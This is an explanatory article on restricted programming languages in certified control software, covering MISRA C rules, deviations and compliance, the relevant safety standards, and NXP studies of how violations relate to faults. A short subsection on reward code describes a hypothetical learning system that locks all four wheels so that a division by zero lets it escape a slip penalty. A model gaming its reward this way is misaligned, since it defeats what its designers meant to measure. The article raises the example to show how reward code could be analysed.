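# Restricted programming languages in certified control software, and what reward code could take from them

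## What do certifiers require of control software, and why restrict its language?

Control software reads sensors and drives machinery, such as an aircraft's control surfaces, a train's brakes or a car's steering. If a failure could kill people, the software usually needs certification, which means that an authority or an independent assessor must accept the developer's evidence that the system meets a safety standard. Developers of certified software usually work in a language subset, which leaves out or limits the features that make programs hard to check.

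The anti-lock brake controller of a car is a typical case. Every ten milliseconds or so it reads the speeds of the four wheels, estimates the speed of the car from them, and computes for each wheel the slip, i.e. how far the wheel lags behind the car. With v for the speed of the car and w for the speed of the wheel at its rim, the slip in per cent is

slip = 100 × (v − w) / v

If the slip is above a threshold, the wheel is about to lock, so the program opens a valve to release the pressure on that brake. Then it waits for the next cycle.

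A certifier wants to know whether the program releases the brake when, and only when, its requirements call for it. The certifier also has to rule out more basic failures. When the car stands still, v is zero and the formula divides by zero. On a small processor with 16-bit integers, the largest number is 32,767. If the program counts speed in tenths of a kilometre per hour, a difference of 40 km/h is 400, and multiplying by 100 gives 40,000, which does not fit. Each cycle must finish before the next one starts, even in the worst case, and the memory must not run out after three hours on a motorway. A tool might be able to check for these failures because doing so takes no knowledge of brakes.

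### What the standards ask for

The European rail standard EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), requires any software rated SIL 1 or above to have an assessor who is organisationally independent of the people building it. The assessor examines the software, the competence of the staff, the test evidence and the control of changes, then gives a professional view on whether the software is fit for use. Assessment is similar in general industry, where the first two entries in the 61508 Association's checklist for assessors (2023) concern overall conformance and planning. Assessors examine the development process because, as CENELEC says in the standard's introduction, nobody knows how to prove the absence of faults in reasonably complex safety-related software.

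The amount of evidence a certifier expects depends on the integrity level, a grade that reflects how severe a failure would be. Avionics has design assurance levels (DAL), rail and general industry have safety integrity levels (SIL), and cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL). For instance, loss of braking at the rear wheels alone typically rates ASIL C, one step below the top. Several of the standards also rate individual techniques at each level, from mandatory or highly recommended down to not recommended. Under the rail standard, a developer who skips a highly recommended technique has to record what replaces it and why, unless the project uses one of the combinations of techniques that the standard approves in advance.

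*A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2021) states that the main standards in all four sectors either mandate or strongly recommend a language subset for critical programs in C. Two of its three authors sit on working groups that write such subsets, so they have an interest in the claim. The standards largely support it, though it needs an update for rail.

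| Sector and standard | Integrity levels, lowest to highest | Language subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Avionics: DO-178C | DAL E to DAL A | No rating of languages by level. The developer's code standards define the language, or the subset of it, in use. |
| Rail: EN 50716 (successor to EN 50128) | Basic Integrity, then SIL 1 to SIL 4 | No entry under that name. A coding standard and a language with fully defined semantics are highly recommended at SIL 1–2 and mandatory at SIL 3–4. Strong typing is highly recommended at SIL 1–4. |
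| Cars: ISO 26262 (2018) | ASIL A to ASIL D | "Use of language subsets" is among the topics for coding guidelines. |
| General industry: IEC 61508 (2010) | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | Plain C is recommended at SIL 1, unrated at SIL 2 and not recommended at SIL 3–4. C with a subset, a coding standard and static analysis is highly recommended at SIL 1–4. |

In the last row, the same language goes from "not recommended" to "highly recommended" at the top two levels once the developer restricts it and checks it with tools. The functional-safety consultancy exida reproduces this row from the standard.

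For rail, CENELEC has instead made the language requirements more general in EN 50716, which replaces EN 50128. National bodies have until 30 October 2026 to withdraw the older standard. The new standard describes the properties a suitable language should have, and developers are expected to analyse their chosen language for weak points, such as pointers in C, and cover them in their coding standard. Dynamic memory allocation, unconditional jumps and recursion count against a language. For a project in C, the effect is probably much the same as before, because a coding standard that covers all of this amounts to a language subset.

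The automotive standard ISO 26262 discourages much the same features. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium's *ISO 26262 vs. Rust Gap Analysis* (2026) reviews its design principles, which include no recursion, no unconditional jumps, no implicit type conversions, restricted use of pointers, and no dynamic objects unless the program tests their creation at run time. A technical report from the IEC (2025) on object-oriented languages adds two more features of concern, garbage collection and dynamic dispatch, where the program chooses which version of a function to call only at run time.

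### Undefined behaviour and run-time errors

Much of the caution is about C, the most common language in embedded systems. The international standard for C leaves some behaviour undefined, meaning that it imposes no requirements on what happens if a program does certain things. Newton and Aschbacher, in *The Challenge of Using C in Safety-Critical Applications*, count nearly two hundred such cases in a draft of the 2011 version, including signed integer overflow. In the brake controller, the 40,000 that does not fit may come out as −25,536. The slip is then negative, as if the wheel were turning faster than the car moves, so the valve stays shut while the wheel locks. Another compiler may produce a different result, and both would conform to the standard.

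C leaves some behavior undefined for the sake of speed. *BARR-C:2018 and MISRA C:2012* (Bagnara, Barr and Hill, 2020) explains that a compiler may assume that signed overflow never happens and omit every check for it. Similarly, shifting a 32-bit number left by 32 places ought to give zero, but Intel's 32-bit processors use only the lowest five bits of the shift count, which are all zero for 32, so the number doesn't change. Making the result the same on every machine would take extra instructions, so C leaves it undefined.

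Testing often misses such faults. In their classification of the MISRA guidelines, Bagnara and colleagues describe a function that sets a pointer only if a device is idle, then calls whatever function the pointer refers to, provided the pointer is not zero. The device is nearly always idle, so the tests pass. When it isn't, the pointer holds whatever value was already in memory, and an attacker who controls that memory can choose which function runs.

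A run-time error is a failure during execution, such as overflow, division by zero or an out-of-range array index. In C, these errors usually cause undefined behaviour. Ada, which is also common in avionics and rail, checks for them while the program runs and raises an exception. An exception is far easier to reason about than undefined behaviour, but engineers must still decide what a brake controller should do if one occurs during an emergency stop.

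### What a tool can decide

In static analysis, a tool examines a program without running it. An analysis is sound if it never misses a fault of the kind it covers, though it may raise false alarms. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that flags every line is sound. Developers want a sound tool that also raises few false alarms.

Whether a tool is sound matters most when it reports nothing. Newton and Aschbacher planted faults in four small C programs and ran a commercial MISRA C checker and eight other tools on them. One of the programs uses a second pointer to shift a pointer 2,048 records past its data, and then writes there. Seven of the nine tools reported nothing on this program. Of the other two, one reported only that the code should use a different name for the null pointer, and the other only that the main function should return an integer. Four tiny programs, tested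 by engineers who go on to recommend a different language, are too few to judge the tools in general, but they do show that a clean report can mean very little.

A tool that is sound and never raises a false alarm would settle the matter, but for an unrestricted language no such tool can exist. Suppose that one could tell, for every program, whether it ever divides by zero. Take any program that contains no division and add a last line that divides by zero. The new program divides by zero exactly if the old one comes to an end. The tool would therefore decide, for any program, whether it ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. (Strictly speaking, a real controller has finite memory, so one could go through all of its states. A single kilobyte has 2^8192 of them.)

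A property is decidable if an algorithm can answer, for every program, whether the program has it. Removing features from a language makes some properties decidable and others easier to check. Without recursion and calls through pointers, a tool can find the maximum stack depth by listing which functions call which and adding up the memory each chain of calls needs. If every loop also has a fixed maximum number of iterations, every program ends, so Turing's proof that halting is undecidable no longer applies. A tool with a model of the processor can then compute an upper bound on the running time. If the program never requests memory while it runs, its memory use is known before it starts.

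One can also replace the property one cares about with a cruder one that is visible in the text. Whether a program ever reads a variable before setting it depends on the path that execution takes, and is undecidable. Whether every declaration comes with an initial value is plain to see. The cruder rule rejects some programs that were fine, and developers pay for the certainty with some rewriting. (The initial value may also be the wrong one, which the rule does not catch.)

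Language restrictions cannot rule out every error, as AbsInt rightly points out, though it sells static analysers and has a commercial interest in saying so. In C, any arithmetic operation or array access can fail, and a brake controller needs arithmetic. The language therefore has to keep these operations, and an analyser has to track the possible values. For example, it might establish that v lies between 0 and 4,000 and warn that the slip formula could divide by zero. If the programmer adds a line that sets the slip to zero whenever v is below 50 (5 km/h), v lies between 50 and 4,000 on the path to the division, and the warning disappears.

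Restricting the language helps even here. If the program uses pointers freely, a write through any of them might change v between the test and the division, and a sound analyser that cannot rule this out must warn again. Bagnara and colleagues, in their comparison of C coding standards, list pointer casts, unions (which let one piece of memory hold values of different types) and backward jumps as features whose restriction analyser designers can exploit.

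### Three ways to restrict a language

MISRA C, a set of guidelines that came out of the car industry in 1998, keeps C but forbids or limits its dangerous features. This suits firms that already have C code, compilers and programmers. Developers may break most of the rules if they record a justification. Because the restricted language is still C, it allows the division in the slip formula, and further analysis and tests are needed to establish that the division is safe.

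SPARK, a subset of Ada, restricts the language further, enough that a tool can try to prove mathematically that no run-time error will occur. It also adds contracts, which state in the code what a subprogram requires of its caller and guarantees in return. The contract of a slip function might require that v is greater than zero. The tool then has to prove this for every call to the function, and where it cannot, the developer has to fix or explain the problem.

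The synchronous languages are small by design, and many of the unwanted programs cannot be written in them at all. Like the brake controller, a synchronous program runs in cycles, each of which reads inputs, computes outputs and updates a fixed memory. Lustre, a French research language from the 1980s, and SCADE, the commercial tool that grew out of it, offer no way to write an endless loop or request more memory. A Lustre program can still divide by zero. Developers also depend on the generator that turns the design into C, so Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), a handbook for SCADE users, refers them to the certification reports on that generator. Factory safety controllers restrict programs further. According to Control Design's *Which IEC 61131-3 languages are best for programmable safety controllers?*, they allow little beyond basic logic, timers and counters, because these are easy to analyse.

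The approaches overlap. Rust has no unconditional jumps, and safe Rust does not let a program read a variable before setting it, so the language itself enforces those restrictions. But Rust allows recursion, and the Safety-Critical Rust Consortium found no check for it in Rust's standard rule checker, so projects still need a rule against recursion and some other way to enforce it.

### Reward code

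A reward function is the rule that scores what a learning system does, and the system is trained to maximise that score. Reward code is the program that implements a reward function, including graders that run tests on a system's output. Reward hacking is getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

Suppose an engineer trains a system to brake a simulated car, reuses the slip formula without the guard, and subtracts a penalty whenever a wheel's slip exceeds 20 per cent. If the system locks all four wheels at once, the car's estimated speed, which is calculated from the wheels, falls to zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The numerical libraries common in machine learning return a special value, "not a number", instead of stopping. The test for whether that value exceeds 20 comes out false, so the system can lock all four wheels without incurring the penalty.

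A sound analyser would have reported the division. If the engineer then added the guard, setting the slip to zero when v is small, the division would be safe but locked wheels would still go unpunished. The real mistake was to estimate the car's speed from the same wheels that are being judged, which the language allows.

No authority certifies reward code today, and certifiers are wary even of systems trained with it. CENELEC rates artificial intelligence and machine learning as not recommended in rail software from SIL 1 to SIL 4, which allows their use only if the developer justifies it. A draft amendment, listed in EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), would clarify these provisions without changing the requirements. Using certifiers' methods on reward code would therefore be voluntary. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much reward hacking comes from faults like the unguarded division,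 which a restricted language and its tools can catch, and on whether any certification practice helps against faults like the speed estimate, which the language and tools cannot catch.

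## How does MISRA C restrict C?

MISRA C is a set of guidelines for writing C, with a procedure for showing that a project has followed them. Its publisher, MISRA, began as the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association and is now a consortium of manufacturers, component suppliers, engineering consultancies and academics. The guidelines do not change the C language, so an ordinary compiler will usually accept a program that ignores them. Checking tools, reviewers and the contract between customer and supplier therefore have to enforce the restrictions.

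### From vehicles to critical systems

In 1994 MISRA published guidelines for developing vehicle software, which called for a restricted subset of a standardised programming language. Ford and Land Rover each had in-house rules for C, which MISRA merged into the first edition of MISRA C in 1998, as Bagnara and colleagues recount. Firms in rail, aerospace, defence and medicine adopted it too, and since 2004 its title has referred to "critical systems" instead of "vehicle based software".

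The 2004 edition also removed the option of using MISRA C without a checking tool. According to MISRA's history of the guidelines, this edition split compound rules into single-issue rules and replaced general rules about undefined behaviour with specific ones. MISRA C:2012, published in March 2013, marked which rules a tool can fully decide. The 2023 edition extended the guidelines to the 2011 and 2018 versions of C and to multithreaded programs. The current edition, MISRA C:2025, made smaller changes.

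MISRA C has 223 guidelines according to *MISRA C 2025*, a list from SciTools, which sells a checking tool. Bagnara and colleagues counted 175 in 2021. Many of the added guidelines cover threads and other features that C gained in 2011.

### How MISRA classifies the guidelines

Each guideline is either a rule or a directive. Whether a program complies with a rule depends only on its source code. Rule 7.1, for example, forbids octal constants. In C, a number that starts with a zero is in base eight, so a programmer who writes the brake controller's threshold of 50 as 050, perhaps to line it up with other numbers, sets it to 40.

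Directives also involve documents, processes or judgement. Directive 3.1 requires all code to be traceable to documented requirements, which no tool can check from the code alone. Directive 4.1 requires developers to minimise run-time failures but does not specify how. Directive 4.15 prohibits floating-point calculations from producing undetected infinities or "not a number" values. The unguarded division that let the simulated car lock its wheels without a penalty would have violated that directive.

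A second classification determines what a developer may do about a guideline that gets in the way.

| Category | Guidelines in MISRA C:2025 | May the developer break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 22 | Never |
| Required | 154 | Only with an approved deviation |
| Advisory | 47 | Yes, without a formal deviation, but the violation goes on record |

MISRA also marks each rule as decidable or undecidable, and states how much code a checker must examine. A checker can test some rules on a single translation unit, which is one source file with the headers it includes. For example, Rule 16.4 requires every switch statement, which picks a branch according to a value, to have a default branch for values the programmer did not list. Other rules require checking the whole system. Rule 8.6 requires each variable or function shared between files to have exactly one definition, and two files that each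 comply on their own can break it when linked together.

The classifications are independent, so a rule can be both mandatory and undecidable. For example, developers may never break Rule 9.1, on uninitialised variables, but no tool can determine in every case whether they have.

### What the rules are there to prevent

Bagnara and colleagues sorted the 175 guidelines of 2021 by their purpose. The largest group, 41 guidelines, covers misuse of the language, the compiler or the library, much of it undefined behaviour. Another 38 guard against code that is easily misread or mistyped, such as octal constants, and 28 restrict features that are useful but hard to get right.

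Rule 9.1 belongs to the first group. It forbids reading a local variable before the program has set it, as this function may do:

```c
int16_t valve_command(int16_t slip)
{
    int16_t command;

    if (slip > 20) {
        command = RELEASE;
    }
    return command;
}
```

If the slip is 20 or less, nothing sets `command`, and the function typically returns whatever the memory held before. That could be the `RELEASE` of an earlier cycle, which would open the valve while the driver is braking normally. Uninitialised memory can also leak secrets. Bagnara and colleagues give a simplified version of a real bug. An operating system reserves space for a device's hardware address, the device may fill only part of it, and the system then copies all of it to a user's program. The unfilled part may contain confidential data from an earlier calculation.

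Rule 17.2 forbids functions from calling themselves, "either directly or indirectly". Indirect recursion is easy to create by accident, for instance when one team's error handler calls another team's logging function, which calls the error handler if the log is full. Each call takes up more of the stack, and on a small processor without memory protection the stack may then overwrite other variables. Recursion is convenient for processing nested data, such as source code, but Bagnara and colleagues note that critical systems don't often need to do this.

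Directive 4.12 forbids dynamic memory allocation, and Rule 21.3 forbids the C library functions for it. A program that doesn't release memory it has finished with eventually runs out, and one that releases memory too early may go on using it after it has been reallocated. Even a program that manages memory correctly can fail if the free memory is fragmented. If 1,000 bytes are free in ten separate pieces of 100, a request for 200 bytes fails. The search for a free piece also takes a variable amount of time, which makes it harder to guarantee that each cycle meets its deadline.

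MISRA C classifies both guidelines on dynamic memory as required, not mandatory, so a project can deviate from them with a good argument. The easiest deviation to defend is in a program that would have enough memory even if it never released any. Lockheed Martin's C++ standard for the Joint Strike Fighter recommends allocating memory only at start-up, when a shortage would show up in the self-tests rather than in flight.

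Several rules deal with implicit conversion, where C silently changes a number from one type to another. Rule 10.3 forbids storing a value in a narrower type, such as a 32-bit number in a 16-bit variable. Rule 10.6 covers a less obvious case:

```c
int32_t scaled = 100 * difference;
```

Suppose `difference` is a 16-bit number with the value 400. The product, 40,000, fits in the 32-bit variable `scaled`, but C multiplies before it widens, so the product overflows on a processor with 16-bit integers. The same line works on a processor with 32-bit integers. Rule 10.6 requires the programmer to widen `difference` explicitly before multiplying, which gives the right answer on both.

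Rule 21.8 bans the library functions that end the program, such as `exit` and `abort`. On a desktop computer, these functions return control to the operating system. A brake controller may not have an operating system, and if its program ends, it stops reading the wheel speeds and the valves may stay where they were. To handle a fault, a programmer therefore has to write code that puts the brakes into a safe state and keeps running.

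None of these rules covers division by zero, or overflow where all the types match. Both fall under Directive 4.1.

### What a checker can conclude

For a decidable rule such as 16.4, a checker can determine whether each switch statement complies. *MISRA Compliance:2020* (MISRA, 2020) adds the condition that the tool is free of defects and that the developer has configured it correctly. For example, a checker that assumes 32-bit integers will give wrong results on code for a 16-bit processor. The check covers only what the rule requires, so it doesn't establish whether the default branch does something sensible.

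For an undecidable rule there is a third answer, "possibly". The following function is much like MISRA's own illustration for Rule 9.1:

```c
int16_t car_speed(void)
{
    int16_t v;

    read_speed(&v);
    return v;
}
```

The function `read_speed` receives the address of `v` and may or may not store a value there. If its code is in another file, a checker that analyses only this file must report "possibly". A checker that analyses the whole program might find that `read_speed` always sets `v` and report "yes", or that it never does and report "no". If `read_speed` sets `v` only when the sensor responds, the result depends on the hardware and is again "possibly". Not all tools report a "possibly" result, and MISRA warns that the absence of a message does not necessarily mean that the code complies.

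The developer can remove the doubt by declaring `int16_t v = 0;`, which lets any checker confirm that the function obeys Rule 9.1. However, if the sensor fails at 120 km/h, `v` stays at zero, the guard on the slip formula treats the car as stationary, and the anti-lock function switches off without warning. It would be better for `read_speed` to report whether it succeeded, because Directive 4.7 then requires the caller to check for failure.

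### What a claim of compliance covers

*MISRA Compliance:2020* defines what it means for a project to be compliant. Only a project, not a company, can be compliant. The definition assumes an acquirer who commissions the software and a supplier who writes it, though they may be two departments of the same firm. They agree at the start how the supplier will apply the guidelines.

Much of the definition is about how people work. The supplier must train its programmers in the language and the guidelines, keep records of their competence, choose and configure its tools carefully, and document how it avoids run-time errors. It must also check code as it is written, because correcting violations at the end means rewriting tested code, which easily introduces new defects. MISRA accepts that changing existing code to comply may do more harm than good if the code has a good track record.

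Therefore, one cannot tell from source code alone whether it is MISRA compliant. Suppose two firms write identical source code and a checker finds no violations in either. If only one firm followed the process and kept the records, only that firm may claim compliance.

The first record is the guideline enforcement plan, which states whether a compiler, an analysis tool or a manual review will check each guideline. For each tool, the supplier records the version and options and keeps evidence that the tool can detect the violations it is meant to find. The supplier can, for example, write small files that each break one guideline and see which ones the tool reports. A supplier who did this with the tools that Newton and Aschbacher tested would have learned how much those tools miss.

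When a tool reports a real violation, the supplier should preferably correct the code. A report can also be a false alarm, a possible violation, or a real problem that breaks no guideline. In these cases the supplier must either change the code or record why it can stay as it is, and a qualified person must approve the record.

### Deviations

A deviation is a violation that the project has formally accepted. MISRA allows deviations for four reasons: better overall code quality (which includes speed), access to hardware that standard C cannot reach, clashes between the project's own code and someone else's code that it uses, and violations inside that other code. MISRA does not allow a deviation for the developer's convenience, or when there is a reasonable way to write the code without one.

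*MISRA Compliance:2020* contains a worked example for Rule 10.6, set in an engine-control project. In shortened form, the record reads as follows.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Record | D_00102, status approved |
| Violation | Two 16-bit unsigned numbers are multiplied and the result goes into a 32-bit variable, without explicit widening first |
| Reason | Code quality (execution time) |
| Background | With explicit widening, the compiler calls a library routine that takes up to 100 clock cycles. Without it, the compiler uses a single one-cycle instruction. The result must be ready within 10 microseconds, or the vehicle may miss its legal emissions target. |
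| Alternatives considered | Faster clock, different processor (about $250,000), different compiler, rewriting the library routine |
| Risk | No consequences; no extra verification needed |
| Where it applies | Ten tagged locations, all using one macro |
| Sign-off | Raised by the software team leader, approved by the engineering director |

Most of this record is exemplary. The problem is real, the alternatives are specific, and a reviewer can find every place the violation occurs. But the entry on risk is wrong because it relies on an earlier claim that, under the C standard, the result is the same with or without the explicit widening.

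Before multiplying two 16-bit unsigned numbers, C converts them to ordinary integers. On this project's compiler, those are signed 32-bit numbers, which go up to 2,147,483,647. If both inputs are 50,000, the product is 2.5 billion, which overflows, and signed overflow is undefined behaviour. The version with explicit widening multiplies unsigned 32-bit numbers, which go up to 4,294,967,295 and can hold the product of any two 16-bit inputs. The one-cycle instruction probably produces the right bits anyway, but the compiler is allowed to assume that the overflow never happens, so the record should have set a limit on the inputs.

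This example is fictitious and comes from a guidance document, so it is limited evidence, but it was written by people who know C very well. MISRA warns that breaking one guideline can undermine another, and that whoever approves deviations needs to be especially knowledgeable. Here, a deviation from Rule 10.6 can lead to a breach of Rule 1.3, which forbids undefined behaviour.

Writing and reviewing deviation records takes skilled people a lot of time, so MISRA provides for deviation permits. A permit describes a common use case and its conditions in advance, so that deviation records can refer to it. MISRA, the acquirer and the supplier can all write permits, and MISRA (2021) announced a set for MISRA C:2012 that is free to download. Permits, including MISRA's own, apply only in projects that accept them.

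The example record cites a permit with five conditions. One requires ordinary integers to have 32 bits, which rules out the 16-bit brake controller, where omitting the explicit widening produces the wrong slip. No condition requires signed inputs, although that would have prevented the overflow, because the largest product of two signed 16-bit numbers is about 1.07 billion, which fits in a signed 32-bit integer.

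### Stricter categories and other people's code

At the start of a project, the two parties also agree on a guideline re-categorisation plan. The plan can make required guidelines mandatory, but it can never loosen required or mandatory ones. It can raise advisory guidelines to required or mandatory, leave them advisory, or mark them "disapplied", which means nobody checks them. MISRA has found a compelling case for deviating from only a few required guidelines, so a project can make most of the rest mandatory.

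How strict the plan is depends on how much the acquirer trusts the supplier. In one arrangement that MISRA describes, the supplier draws up its own plan and deviations and the acquirer reviews them at milestones, so the acquirer may reject a deviation after the supplier has written code that depends on it. In another arrangement, most guidelines are mandatory from the start and every deviation must fit a permit that both sides have approved. This gives the acquirer more control, but work may stop while the parties negotiate a new permit.

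Most projects include code from elsewhere, such as device drivers, operating systems, mathematical libraries, the output of modelling tools, and code from earlier products. MISRA calls this adopted code. Often the supplier can't change it, and sometimes the supplier has only the compiled version. Adopted code may therefore have its own re-categorisation plan, in which fewer guidelines are mandatory. The supplier still has to review every violation, and code that breaks a guideline that MISRA itself classes as mandatory cannot count as compliant. The C standard library is exempt because it is part of the compiler.

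Adopted code can also cause violations in the project's own code. In MISRA's example, an adopted header file defines a macro that tests whether a value differs from 0. The definition causes no violation by itself, but when a programmer applies the macro to a pointer, it expands into a comparison with a plain 0. This breaks Rule 11.9, and the checker reports the violation in the programmer's own file.

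MISRA says that compliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for adopted code to be good, and that the supplier has to ask separately whether the code was developed to an adequate level of safety and security.

At the end of the project the supplier produces a guideline compliance summary, which lists each guideline as "compliant", "deviations", "violations" or "disapplied". The last two are possible only for advisory guidelines. Each entry reflects the worst case in the whole project. If the supplier's own code obeys Rule 10.6 everywhere but one adopted driver has a deviation from it, the entry is "deviations". The acquirer receives the summary with the enforcement plan, the permits and the deviation records, and can look up the basis for each entry. The supplier itself makes the claim of compliance, and the value of that claim depends on how thoroughly the acquirer or an assessor examines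 these documents.

### The 2025 edition

MISRA C:2025 came out two years after its predecessor, while the two editions before that were about ten years apart. Qt, which sells a MISRA checker, refers to a "rolling-release model" in its webinar announcement *MISRA Monday 2026* (2026). Smaller and more frequent editions suit tool vendors, but project teams must decide whether to switch to each one.

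LDRA's *MISRA C 2025* (2025) lists four new rules and 79 changed guidelines, most of which changed only in explanation or wording. LDRA, too, sells a checker, and it employs the chairman of the MISRA C working group. Two of the new rules, 8.18 and 8.19, govern where programmers may declare variables that several files share. Rule 11.11 requires an explicit comparison when testing whether a pointer is null, so `if (ptr)` becomes `if (ptr != NULL)`. Rule 19.3 forbids storing an integer in a union and reading the same bits back as a floating-point number.

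The vendors disagree about Rule 11.11, which LDRA lists as advisory and SciTools as required. SciTools is probably right, because the rule is worded "shall not", which MISRA normally reserves for required and mandatory guidelines.

The change that got the most attention was to Rule 15.5, which advised programmers to give every function a single exit, at its end. MISRA has now "disapplied" the rule by default for everyone, whereas previously it was mainly up to each project to decide whether to disapply an advisory guideline. Qt's *MISRA C:2025* explains that MISRA no longer expects anyone to comply with the rule or enforce it, but that IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 still encourage similar measures, so some projects may have to keep it.

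Rozenau (2025), in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, traces the rule back to assembly language, where a program can jump anywhere. In C, every return statement leads safely back to the caller. Rozenau works for Parasoft, another vendor, and Parasoft's *MISRA C 2025* names him as a contributor to the edition. He says the working group kept the rule because some organisations still enforce it.

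The brake controller shows why programmers disliked the rule. The natural way to write the slip function with the guard is to return zero if the car is nearly standing still and otherwise return the result of the formula, which makes two exits. With only one exit, the function needs an extra variable to hold the result, and a programmer can forget to set it.

### AI-generated code

MISRA has had guidance on automatically generated code since 2007. MISRA (2025), in its introduction to automatic code generation, describes tools that translate a model, usually a diagram of the control system, into C. The generated code can contain undefined behaviour, just as handwritten code can, so MISRA says that similar criteria can apply to both. The document does not mention language models.

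MISRA C makes some concessions for generated code. In Flaherty's *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, Jill Britton of the tool vendor Perforce, a member of the MISRA C working group, gives the example of a variable name in which the letter l could be mistaken for the digit 1. This doesn't matter if no human will ever read or modify the code.

According to Rozenau, MISRA makes no such concessions for code from large language models and holds it to the same standard as code written by people. He says the committee wants this code to go through static analysis, peer review and unit tests, because language models lack the deterministic guarantees of model-based generators. Britton made the matter sound less settled when the edition came out, telling Flaherty that people were concerned about AI generation and "what to do about that".

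The stricter treatment makes sense by MISRA's own reasoning. Developers read and edit the code a language model writes, so the rules on readability still have a purpose. There is also less to check that code against. Under ISO 26262, a developer who generates code from a design model has to run both on the same test cases and compare the results, but a request typed in English cannot be run.

### Rust and memory safety

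The compiler for Rust, a rival to C, rejects many memory errors, and some commentators now argue that C is unfit for high-integrity software. The MISRA C working group "respectfully disagrees". In an addendum to the guidelines, MISRA (2025) matches each of the 42 memory-safety entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, to at least one relevant guideline. Three of the addendum's four main contributors work for firms that sell MISRA checkers.

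The tally is weaker evidence than it looks. MISRA rates its own coverage as weak for five of the entries. These include integer overflow and the use of null pointers, for which it can cite only the directive to minimise run-time failures. Where it rates the coverage as strong, a rule forbids the error, but a tool may still be unable to find it. For instance, Rule 18.1 forbids moving a pointer outside its array, but seven of Newton and Aschbacher's nine tools missed this error in the program that contained it.

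In safe Rust, the compiler rejects some out-of-range array indexes, and the rest stop the program at run time instead of overwriting memory. This is a stronger guarantee than a rule that a checker may fail to enforce. But a brake controller that stops is still a hazard, whether it stops because of a bad index or a call to `exit`.

Rozenau reports that a further MISRA addendum assesses how far the MISRA C guidelines apply to Rust, and he sees it as a step towards guidelines for Rust itself. Those guidelines could drop Rule 9.1, which safe Rust already enforces, but would still need the rule against recursion.

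## Does complying with MISRA C reduce faults?

Complying with MISRA C may well reduce faults, but nobody seems to have measured this properly. Two studies at the chipmaker NXP came closest, by comparing violations of MISRA C with the faults that developers later fixed. Violations of most rules predicted faults poorly. Defenders of MISRA C answer that this comparison tests the wrong thing, and they are partly right.

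### Two studies at NXP

Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, examined the driver for a small card that let a phone receive television. They had 214 versions of the driver, which was about 91,000 lines of C, dating from August 2006 to June 2007. The developers had not followed any coding standard. This was essential to the study, because developers who follow MISRA C remove violations before anyone can see whether they would have caused faults.

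The two researchers used a tool to check every version against the 2004 edition, whose rule numbers differ from today's, and traced each violating line through the project's history. NXP's records linked each fault report to the lines that developers changed to fix it. The researchers counted a violation as a hit if a developer changed or deleted its line as part of a fix, and as a false alarm if the line changed for some other reason or survived to the end of the project.

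Some hits are luck. About 17 per cent of all lines in the history were part of some fix, so a predictor that picks lines at random would be right 17 per cent of the time. For a rule with n violations, the probability that the random predictor scores exactly r hits is

P(r) = C(n, r) × 0.17^r × 0.83^(n − r)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r lines out of n. A rule passed if the random predictor had at least a 95 per cent chance of scoring no more hits than the rule did.

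The driver violated 72 of the 141 rules. Of those 72, nine passed and 29 had no hits. The clearest success was Rule 14.2, which forbids statements that do nothing, such as `c == d;` where the programmer meant `c = d;`. Its 258 violations included about 67 hits (26 per cent), whereas random picking would have produced 44.

Both totals are less reliable than they look. The test counts a tie with the random predictor as a success. Four of the nine successful rules had only two violations each, one of which was a hit. Two lines picked at random include at least one faulty line 31 per cent of the time (1 − 0.83²), so these four results are weak evidence that the rules predict faults. Similarly, ten of the 29 rules that never hit had three violations or fewer. But violations as a whole also predicted faults poorly, with fewer than one in ten on a line that a fix touched.

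In *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009), Boogerd and Moonen repeated the exercise on a larger component of NXP's television platform, with about 40 releases. Much of this code was mature, and the developers changed only 17 per cent of the files. A rule's violations can seem to predict faults merely because they are in the files that developers were working on, so Boogerd and Moonen also compared each rule with random picking within the changed files. Ten of the 88 rules with violations consistently did better than chance, with hit rates of 10 to 40 per cent in those files.

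Boogerd and Moonen report that only Rule 8.1, which requires a visible declaration for every function, did well in both projects, but in their tables Rule 12.13, on mixing `++` and `--` with other operators, did too. A list of nine rules and a list of ten, each drawn at random from 88, would share one rule on average, so an overlap of one or two could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is better for three of the ten rules in the second project. These three concern conversions between arithmetic types, and a mistake in such a conversion makes the brake controller's slip overflow. An architect on the project also suspected these conversions, and the team was already correcting them. He considered violations of the other rules less harmful. Boogerd and Moonen recommend that a project start with a few rules suited to its field and add others that turn out to predict its faults.

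The hit rates are probably too low, as the researchers acknowledge, because some fixes only add code. Suppose a checker flags the unguarded division in the slip formula, and the programmer adds a guard above it. The division itself doesn't change, so a correct warning would count as a false alarm.

Boogerd and Moonen also compared the density of violations with the density of open faults from version to version. While the developers of the driver were adding features, no rule showed a significant correlation. Once they turned to fixing faults, 40 rules had a positive correlation and nine a negative one. In their conclusion, Boogerd and Moonen mention only a negative correlation between violations and faults. This doesn't match their results, so the conclusion shouldn't be quoted alone.

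These correlations mean little. Rule 2.3 was violated only once in the whole history, and that violation was not a hit, yet the rule had a positive correlation with p < 0.0001. Rule 8.1 had a strongly negative correlation, even though it was one of the nine rules that did better than chance. In the second project there was no overall relation.

### Could compliance add faults?

Boogerd and Moonen suggest that full compliance might even have made the driver less reliable. Any edit may introduce a new fault, so correcting a harmless violation carries a risk and brings no benefit. They use Adams's estimate, published in IBM's research journal in 1984, that a correction has about a 15 per cent chance of introducing another fault. On that estimate, a rule is worth enforcing only if more than 15 per cent of its violations are real faults.

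Here is the calculation for three of the rules in the driver, if the developers had corrected every violation:

| Rule (2004 edition) | Violations | Faults removed | Faults added at 15% | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2: no statements without effect | 258 | 67 | 39 | 28 fewer |
| 10.1: implicit integer conversions | 516 | 57 | 77 | 20 more |
| 14.7: a single exit per function | 402 | 8 | 60 | 52 more |

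By this standard, 61 of the 72 rules would do more harm than good. Of these, 29 had no hits, so they would fail however small the risk is.

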